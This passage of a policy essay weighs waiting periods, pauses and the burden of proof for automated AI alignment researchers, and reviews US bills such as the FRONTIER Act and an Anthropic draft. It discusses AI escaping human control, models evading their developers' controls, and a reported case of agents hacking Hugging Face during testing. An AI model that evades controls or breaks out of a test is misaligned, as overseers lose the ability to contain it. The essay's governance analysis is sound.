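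annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes a stricter wait, which would start at 10 days and might rise to 90. The developer would file a short digital fingerprint of the model with an auditor and could then use the model only for safety testing until the time was up. An auditor could enforce this more easily, because nobody would have to decide whether a research project was really about safety. But the new model couldn't do alignment research during the wait either.

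The longest of these proposals is the AI Futures Project's "Plan A". Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* describes it as a joint pause by the US and China of a couple of years. The table gives the share of the model's 10,000 expert-years that researchers could finish in each period:

| Period | Agents for everything | Half agents, half tools | Tools only |
|---|---|---|---|
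| 14 days (Anthropic's experiment) | 19% | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| 60 days (Amodei's lower figure) | 82% | 6% | 3% |
| 90 days (Amodei's upper figure) | All | 9% | 5% |
| 9 months (AI Futures Project's age limit) | All | 29% | 15% |
| 2 years (Plan A) | All | 77% | 40% |

Amodei's 90-day wait is long enough only if agents can do nearly all the research. The wait would apply again to each much stronger model, but capabilities research would continue during each wait, using older models, so even ten waits wouldn't give the mixed team most of the time it needs.

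Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days for every new model would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months in total, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. These are the middle values of very wide ranges.

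Anthropic also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that this let the company move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. So even a short delay can help some kinds of safety work. But Lifland estimates that the postponement would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues.

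Most restriction advocates think the waits are far too short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calculates that if AI is six generations away from escaping human control, six waits of 14 days would gain 84 days. He wants Anthropic to stop, even if its competitors don't.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until federal rules are in place, Common Dreams reports.

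Lifland supports the waiting period but thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, even with AI speeding up safety research. Since the American lead over China is much shorter than that, he concludes that the US probably needs an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume as slowly as the US could without losing.

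Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. That objection is much weaker against a rule that binds everyone than against a partial one. thezvi wants Amodei to say plainly whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included all the relevant parties. If he said yes, his dispute with restriction advocates would mostly be about whether such a pause is possible. But thezvi presumes he would say no, and Amodei's other reasons, that AI will bring great benefits and that people can build it safely, would apply even if every country took part.

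## Who should bear the burden of proof

Nobody can yet prove that autonomous alignment researchers are safe enough to rely on, or that the world could manage without them. Governments still have to permit or prohibit them, so it matters which side loses when the evidence is inconclusive. The laboratories would lose under Aguirre's licensing scheme, while the government usually would under the main bill before the US Congress and a rival draft from Anthropic. It would probably be best to divide the burden, with laboratories having to show that their systems are safe and restriction advocates that a ban would hold.

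### Three separate questions

Arguments about the burden of proof often mix up who must produce the evidence, how strong it must be, and what happens to the AI in the meantime. Suppose the best evidence leaves a 10 per cent chance that an automated researcher is dangerous. The result then depends on the exact rule:

| Rule | Who wins at 10 per cent |
|---|---|
| The laboratory must show that the chance of danger is below 5 per cent | The government |
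| The government must show that the system is more likely dangerous than not | The laboratory |
| The government must show that the chance of danger is at least 5 per cent | The government |

The top rule puts the burden of proof on the laboratory and the bottom rule puts it on the government, but both use the same threshold, so they give the same result whenever somebody can estimate the danger. If nobody can, the side with the burden loses. A government that wants to be strict can therefore accept the burden of proof, as long as it doesn't have to prove very much.

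The rules in force while a court considers a case can matter more than the final ruling. If the court takes a year to decide and the agents keep working, they could help train several new generations of AI before the government wins. If the agents are switched off for that year, a laboratory that was in the right loses a year of research.

### What each side has to show

The dispute over automated alignment research involves at least three claims, and each side relies on different ones:

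| Claim | Who relies on it | Who could best produce the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous researchers can be made safe enough | Laboratories | Laboratories, which have the models and the records of their behaviour |
| Permitted tools can't do the work in time | Laboratories | Laboratories, by comparing free agents with agents that need approval |
| A tool-only rule can hold for as long as necessary | Restriction advocates | Governments, which would have to enforce it |

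A laboratory that could show its agents were almost harmless wouldn't need the claim about tools, because it wouldn't have to prove that it needed the agents. The claim matters when some risk remains and the laboratory argues that the risk is worth taking. It is also fairly cheap to test. The human reviewers who accept or reject each method in the experiment described earlier would cost about $170,000, which is very little for a company that wants to base its safety plan on the result.

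Advocates of tool-only restrictions don't have to prove that tools can do alignment research quickly, unless they expect the restrictions to collapse before slower research could finish.

### The case for putting the burden on laboratories

Laboratories create the risk and know the most about it. If the government had to prove that a system was dangerous, a company could improve its chances by not looking hard for problems. Outsiders may also find the evidence harder to interpret over time. In AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), Nat Purser, who works for an institute that supports mandatory audits, warns that more powerful models are harder to oversee and their reasons for acting are getting harder to understand.

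The two possible mistakes also differ in whether people can correct them. A government can lift an unnecessary ban, but humans might never regain control from a superintelligence. Most of the people who would suffer haven't agreed to the risk. AP cites Amodei's estimate, from last year, of a one in four chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly". His figure covers much more than automated research, but it is hard to think of another industry that could say this about its product and leave the government to prove the danger.

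Aviation and medicine already put the burden of proof on the manufacturer. An airliner's designer has to show that a failure that would prevent a safe landing is extremely improbable, which regulators usually take to mean a chance of less than one in a billion per flight hour. In the United States, a drug company has to show that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it.

American law treats dietary supplements differently from new drugs, and the difference gives some idea of how much the burden of proof matters. Since 1994 the government has had to prove that a supplement is unsafe. The Food and Drug Administration proposed limits on the stimulant ephedra in 1997, after reports of serious harm, but its ban didn't take effect until 2004. A company that wanted to sell ephedra as a new drug would have had to prove that it was safe before anyone could buy it.

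These comparisons are better evidence about who should have the burden of proof than about how much they should have to prove. Aircraft engineers can estimate very small risks because they understand the physics and have a century of accidents to learn from. A drug trial puts only its volunteers at risk. Nobody can measure the risk of a takeover by testing several superintelligences and counting how many take over, because a single takeover would put everyone at risk.

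This side can also cite Aguirre's argument that almost everyone still gets the benefits if people wait, while rushing could end in catastrophe. In *Keep the Future Human* he accepts that slower progress towards curing disease is "a real cost". But he argues that new cures would be of little use if AI caused a global conflict or the collapse of society, and that humans with AI tools should get the first try at finding cures.

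"Almost everyone" hides a lot of people, since about 60 million die each year. The argument also works only if rivals wait too.

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025 and Bengio signed, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". Public buy-in is a matter of consent, which no amount of safety evidence could supply. The requirement for scientific consensus is demanding, because the ban would presumably stay if a third of the experts remained unconvinced. The statement doesn't say who should have to convince them.

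The statement covers only superintelligence. A human-level automated alignment researcher could be legal under it, and might do some of the research that leads to a consensus. A tool-only rule would also prohibit that researcher, so the rule's supporters need an argument that goes further than the statement.

### The case for putting it on restriction advocates

In a free country, people can usually do what they like unless the government has a good reason to stop them. Prohibiting a technology has drawbacks, and those who want to prohibit it should justify them. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) makes this kind of argument against a bill that would require federal testing before release. It objects that companies would spend time and money on compliance that they could have used to keep America ahead in AI. It quotes Dean Ball, of the Foundation for American Innovation,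 who calls the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI."

A burden of proof that nobody can meet also amounts to a ban. Aguirre is open about this in his own scheme, but a legislature might vote for a "licence" without noticing that no company could get one. A legislature that wants a ban should have to defend it openly.

Anyone who wants to ban automated alignment researchers should show that there is another way to make AI safe. When a regulator rejects a drug for lack of evidence, the disease usually gets no worse. But if a government bans automated alignment researchers while companies elsewhere keep making AI more capable, it may increase the danger it was worried about.

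Restriction advocates can reply that the research would have no deadline under a universal rule. This is a good reply if the rule holds, so they owe some evidence that it would, such as a way to detect secret training runs or a reason to expect rival governments to comply. They owe this evidence even if laboratories create the risk, because a partial rule could create a risk of its own.

The argument from consent also applies to both sides. People who would have lived longer with AI-designed medicines haven't consented to a ban either. But they could at least vote against the government that imposed the ban, while nobody outside a company gets a vote on what it trains.

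Finally, if governments have the power to stop AI on thin evidence, they can misuse it. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models for everyone. Lawfare reports that the government did not make the legal basis public. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* attributes the order to concern that people could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and use it for cyberattacks. Anthropic replied that other models already had the same ability, and more than 100 cybersecurity leaders agreed. The suspension lasted nearly three weeks.

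### Sunstein's criticism of precaution

Putting the burden on laboratories is a form of the precautionary principle. In its strong version, governments should regulate a possible danger even if the evidence is weak and the costs are high. Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who later ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations, argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong version forbids everything, because every option carries risks. Banning a pesticide may protect wildlife but spread malaria, so the principle would prohibit both the pesticide and the ban. Similarly, giving up nuclear power avoids nuclear accidents but may mean burning more coal.

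He thought people fail to notice this because they look at only some of the risks. They worry about dangers that are easy to imagine and feel losses more strongly than missed gains. A hostile superintelligence is much easier to imagine than an alignment technique that nobody discovered because the agents were illegal.

Applied to AI, the criticism is that using automated researchers could cause a catastrophe, and so could not using them. If the mere possibility of catastrophe is enough to prohibit something, a government can neither permit automated researchers nor ban them.

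One reply is that Sunstein himself accepted a narrower "anti-catastrophe" principle for cases where the worst outcome is terrible and nobody can assign reliable probabilities. Under this principle, people should give special weight to avoiding that outcome, while still considering the burdens that precautions impose and any catastrophic risks they create.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner explained when such a principle makes sense in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006). Adapting an idea from John Rawls, he argued that it is reasonable to choose the option with the least bad worst case if decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, they care little about gaining more than that option guarantees, and the other options could have unacceptable results. He also required the dangers to be realistic, so a far-fetched story about the harm from a ban doesn't count.

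The condition about probabilities fits automated alignment research well. The condition about gains is more doubtful, since someone with a fatal disease may care a great deal about getting superintelligence five years earlier. Choosing the least bad worst case doesn't help if the ban could also end in catastrophe, because both options then have the same worst case and Sunstein's criticism applies again.

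Daniel Steel proposed a more useful test in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015): the version of the principle that justifies a precaution must not also rule it out. A tool-only rule that binds every developer could pass, because the usual way for a ban to cause a catastrophe is that somebody else builds the dangerous system, which such a rule would forbid. A rule that binds only American companies would have more trouble passing. If a modest chance of catastrophe justifies banning the agents, and the ban leaves a similar chance that a foreign developer causes one, the principle also counts against the ban.

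### A decision rule

Sunstein's criticism suggests comparing the risks of both choices. Let p be the chance of catastrophe if a government permits autonomous researchers, and q the chance if it prohibits them. L is the loss from a catastrophe and D is the cost of the delay that a prohibition causes. The expected loss is pL if the government permits the agents and qL + D if it prohibits them, so it should permit them only if

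pL < qL + D

or, dividing by L and rearranging,

p − q < D/L

Suppose D/L is 1 per cent and p is 5 per cent. If q is 2 per cent, a prohibition reduces the risk by three percentage points and causes a delay as bad as one percentage point of risk, so the government should prohibit the agents. If q is 6 per cent, a prohibition both increases the risk and causes the delay, so the government should permit them. The two policies are equally good if q is 4 per cent.

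A large p therefore isn't enough by itself to justify a ban. Permitting the agents could be right even if p were 25 per cent, provided that q was 25 per cent too. A case for either policy is incomplete unless it compares the danger of the agents with the danger of falling behind.

The figure of 1 per cent for D/L has some basis in the earlier model, where banning the agents delayed safe superintelligence by 2.4 years if they could do half the work. If safe superintelligence would prevent half of the world's 60 million deaths a year, that delay would lead to about 72 million more deaths, or 0.9 per cent of the 8 billion people whom a catastrophe could kill. For a 20-year delay, the figure would be 7.5 per cent. But if L also includes everyone who might live in the future, D/L becomes tiny for any ordinary delay, and all that matters is whether p is larger than q.

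The claim that a rule can hold enters through q. An earlier example gave the rule a 10 per cent chance of collapsing each year, or about 41 per cent over five years. Let c be the chance of catastrophe if it collapses, and suppose the chance is 1 per cent if it holds:

q = 0.41c + 0.59 × 0.01

With p at 5 per cent and D/L at 1 per cent, prohibition is better as long as c is below about 8.3 per cent. So even a fairly fragile rule could be worth having, unless its collapse would leave the world considerably worse off than permission would have. That could happen if developers in some countries secretly carried on while alignment research slowed down everywhere else.

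Nobody has reliable values for p and q. Suppose experts can agree only that p is between 2 and 10 per cent and q is between 1 and 8 per cent. The difference p − q could then be anything from −6 to 9 percentage points. With estimates this imprecise, laboratories cannot show that the difference is below 1 point and restriction advocates cannot show that it is above 1 point, so whichever side has the burden of proof loses.

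Assigning a burden of proof gives one of the parties advising a government a reason to do the research that would narrow the range. Without one, the government can still act on its best guess, but most of the people offering it guesses have something to gain from the answer. It makes sense to divide the burden because laboratories are better placed to estimate p, and advocates and governments are better placed to estimate q.

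A temporary ban can also be worth more than either permanent choice if people learn something during it. Suppose p is equally likely to be 1 or 9 per cent, q is 4.5 per cent, and a year of testing would reveal which value of p is right. Counting lives the same way, a year's delay loses about 0.4 per cent of L, and a full prohibition still loses 1 per cent.

| Choice | Expected loss, as a share of L |
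|---|---|
| Permit now | 5% |
| Prohibit now | 5.5% |
| Test for a year, then permit if p is 1% and prohibit if it is 9% | About 3.5% |
| Wait a year, learn nothing, then permit | 5.4% |

This is a good argument for stopping the agents while somebody tests them, and Amodei's waiting period relies on a similar idea. The argument assumes that no rival causes a catastrophe during the year and that the tests are accurate. If a flawed safety assessment put the risk at 1 per cent when it was actually 9, the government would be more confident in permitting the agents even though they were no less dangerous.

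### How proposed laws assign it

Congress has not yet passed a federal AI law. In September 2026, the heads of the leading AI companies signed an accord with President Trump that relies mostly on voluntary measures, AP reports. State laws impose some duties, but for now a lab can generally build an automated researcher unless someone finds a reason to stop it.

The main bill is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July. It would require the largest developers to hire a licensed, independent organisation to assess whether they reduce catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it, considering the probability and size of both. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) points out that other large developers would only need an audit of whether they followed their own safety framework.

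The bill's test resembles the decision rule above, but it has no q. It compares a model's benefits with the model's own risk and leaves out the risk of going without the model. A company could try to count a safer successor among the benefits of an automated alignment researcher. It would then have to show that the successor was safer, which is the problem its safety assessments already have.

An unfavourable assessment wouldn't by itself stop the developer. For that, the Secretary of Commerce would need to find an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning a present or impending risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model would have to do this in one of several ways, such as helping someone make a weapon or evading its developer's control. The procedure would then run as follows:

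1. The Secretary issues a provisional order on a preliminary judgement. The developer normally gets a chance to respond or fix the problem first, but not if the danger is too urgent.
2. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days to decide it. At the hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order.
3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. The Secretary can replace it with a final order, which lasts 90 days and can be renewed only on a new finding.
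4. The developer can challenge a final order in court, but the order stays in force unless the court suspends it.

The government has the burden of proof, but the bill makes it fairly light. The Secretary can stop the model before proving anything, and an officer chosen by the Secretary may run the hearing. A court could overturn a final order only if the developer showed that it was "arbitrary, capricious", an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful.

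The FRONTIER Act could directly affect bootstrapping because its orders can cover development and internal use as well as release. An order suspending a model would also apply by default to later models trained in substantial part on its outputs. If the Secretary suspended Agent 3, the company couldn't avoid the order by training Agent 4 largely on text that Agent 3 had written.

Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October 2026, would give the government a heavier burden. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to halt a model, and no other part of the government could suspend it. The risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls. A model would therefore stay in use until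 the government persuaded the judge.

Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that the government couldn't act against a model that seemed likely to kill only a few people. This is true, but the FRONTIER Act uses the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion. The bigger difference between the two is that under the FRONTIER Act the Secretary can stop a model and justify the decision afterwards, while under Anthropic's draft the government has to justify it beforehand.

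The draft is also narrower than the company's earlier proposals. The *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) listed automated research and development as one of four main risks because it could make the other three worse. That risk is missing from the draft's reported grounds for halting a model. The framework also suggested that an agency might act provisionally in an emergency and reverse its decision if a court didn't agree.

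thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes a defense of the draft by Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government. He wrote that the draft is meant to have Commerce ask a court to block a model with dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards, backed by an independent evaluator's assessment. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI considers the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act. But in comments quoted in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, he allows that weaker shutdown powers might make sense for someone who doesn't trust the executive branch. Anthropic has an obvious reason to distrust it after the events of June.

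The testing bill that Ball objected to, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, starts from the opposite default. Developers would have to submit their most powerful models to the Energy Department before releasing them, or pay a fine of $1 million a day. Reason describes this as testing and approval, while Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes release as conditional on compliance. If compliance only means handing over the model and data, a developer must produce evidence but can still release the model when the evidence is inconclusive. The bill might also not cover automated researchers, because a company can use them for years without putting them on the market.

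A bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran has a similar gap. It would let the Homeland Security Department order a slowdown or shutdown of powerful systems, but Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that it covers only systems offered to others and incidents outside structured testing. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, a breach that began in a test of an unreleased model.

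| Proposal | Who must make the case | What they must show | If the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre's licence for systems strong in all three properties | Developer | A guarantee that the risk of major harm is low enough | The developer can't train or use the system |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Not specified | Scientific consensus on safety, and public support | The ban stays |
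| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | Developer | Compliance with federal testing, and perhaps a pass | Depends on whether the developer needs a pass |
| FRONTIER Act's emergency powers | Government, after a provisional order | "Adequate evidence" of an imminent catastrophic risk | The developer can resume within 45 days |
| Anthropic's draft | Government, before a judge | A foreseeable and imminent risk of one of three kinds | The developer carries on |

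The requirement of an imminent risk suits a model that is about to help someone release a virus, but not bootstrapping, where the damage may come several generations after the mistake. A Secretary might want to stop the process at Agent 3 because of a 2 per cent chance of a hidden flaw that might matter only when Agent 10 took over the research. Even if such small risks add up over the generations, the Secretary might have to describe this one as an impending catastrophe. Few judges would accept that description, and under the wording of either text they would be right to reject it.

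Some of the FRONTIER Act's supporters want to change this. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent checks on AI, welcomed the bill but asked for powers to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent. On 19 November Trahan outlined revisions that would let officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). An official could then object that a laboratory's safety assessment was too weak without proving that its next model was about to cause a disaster.
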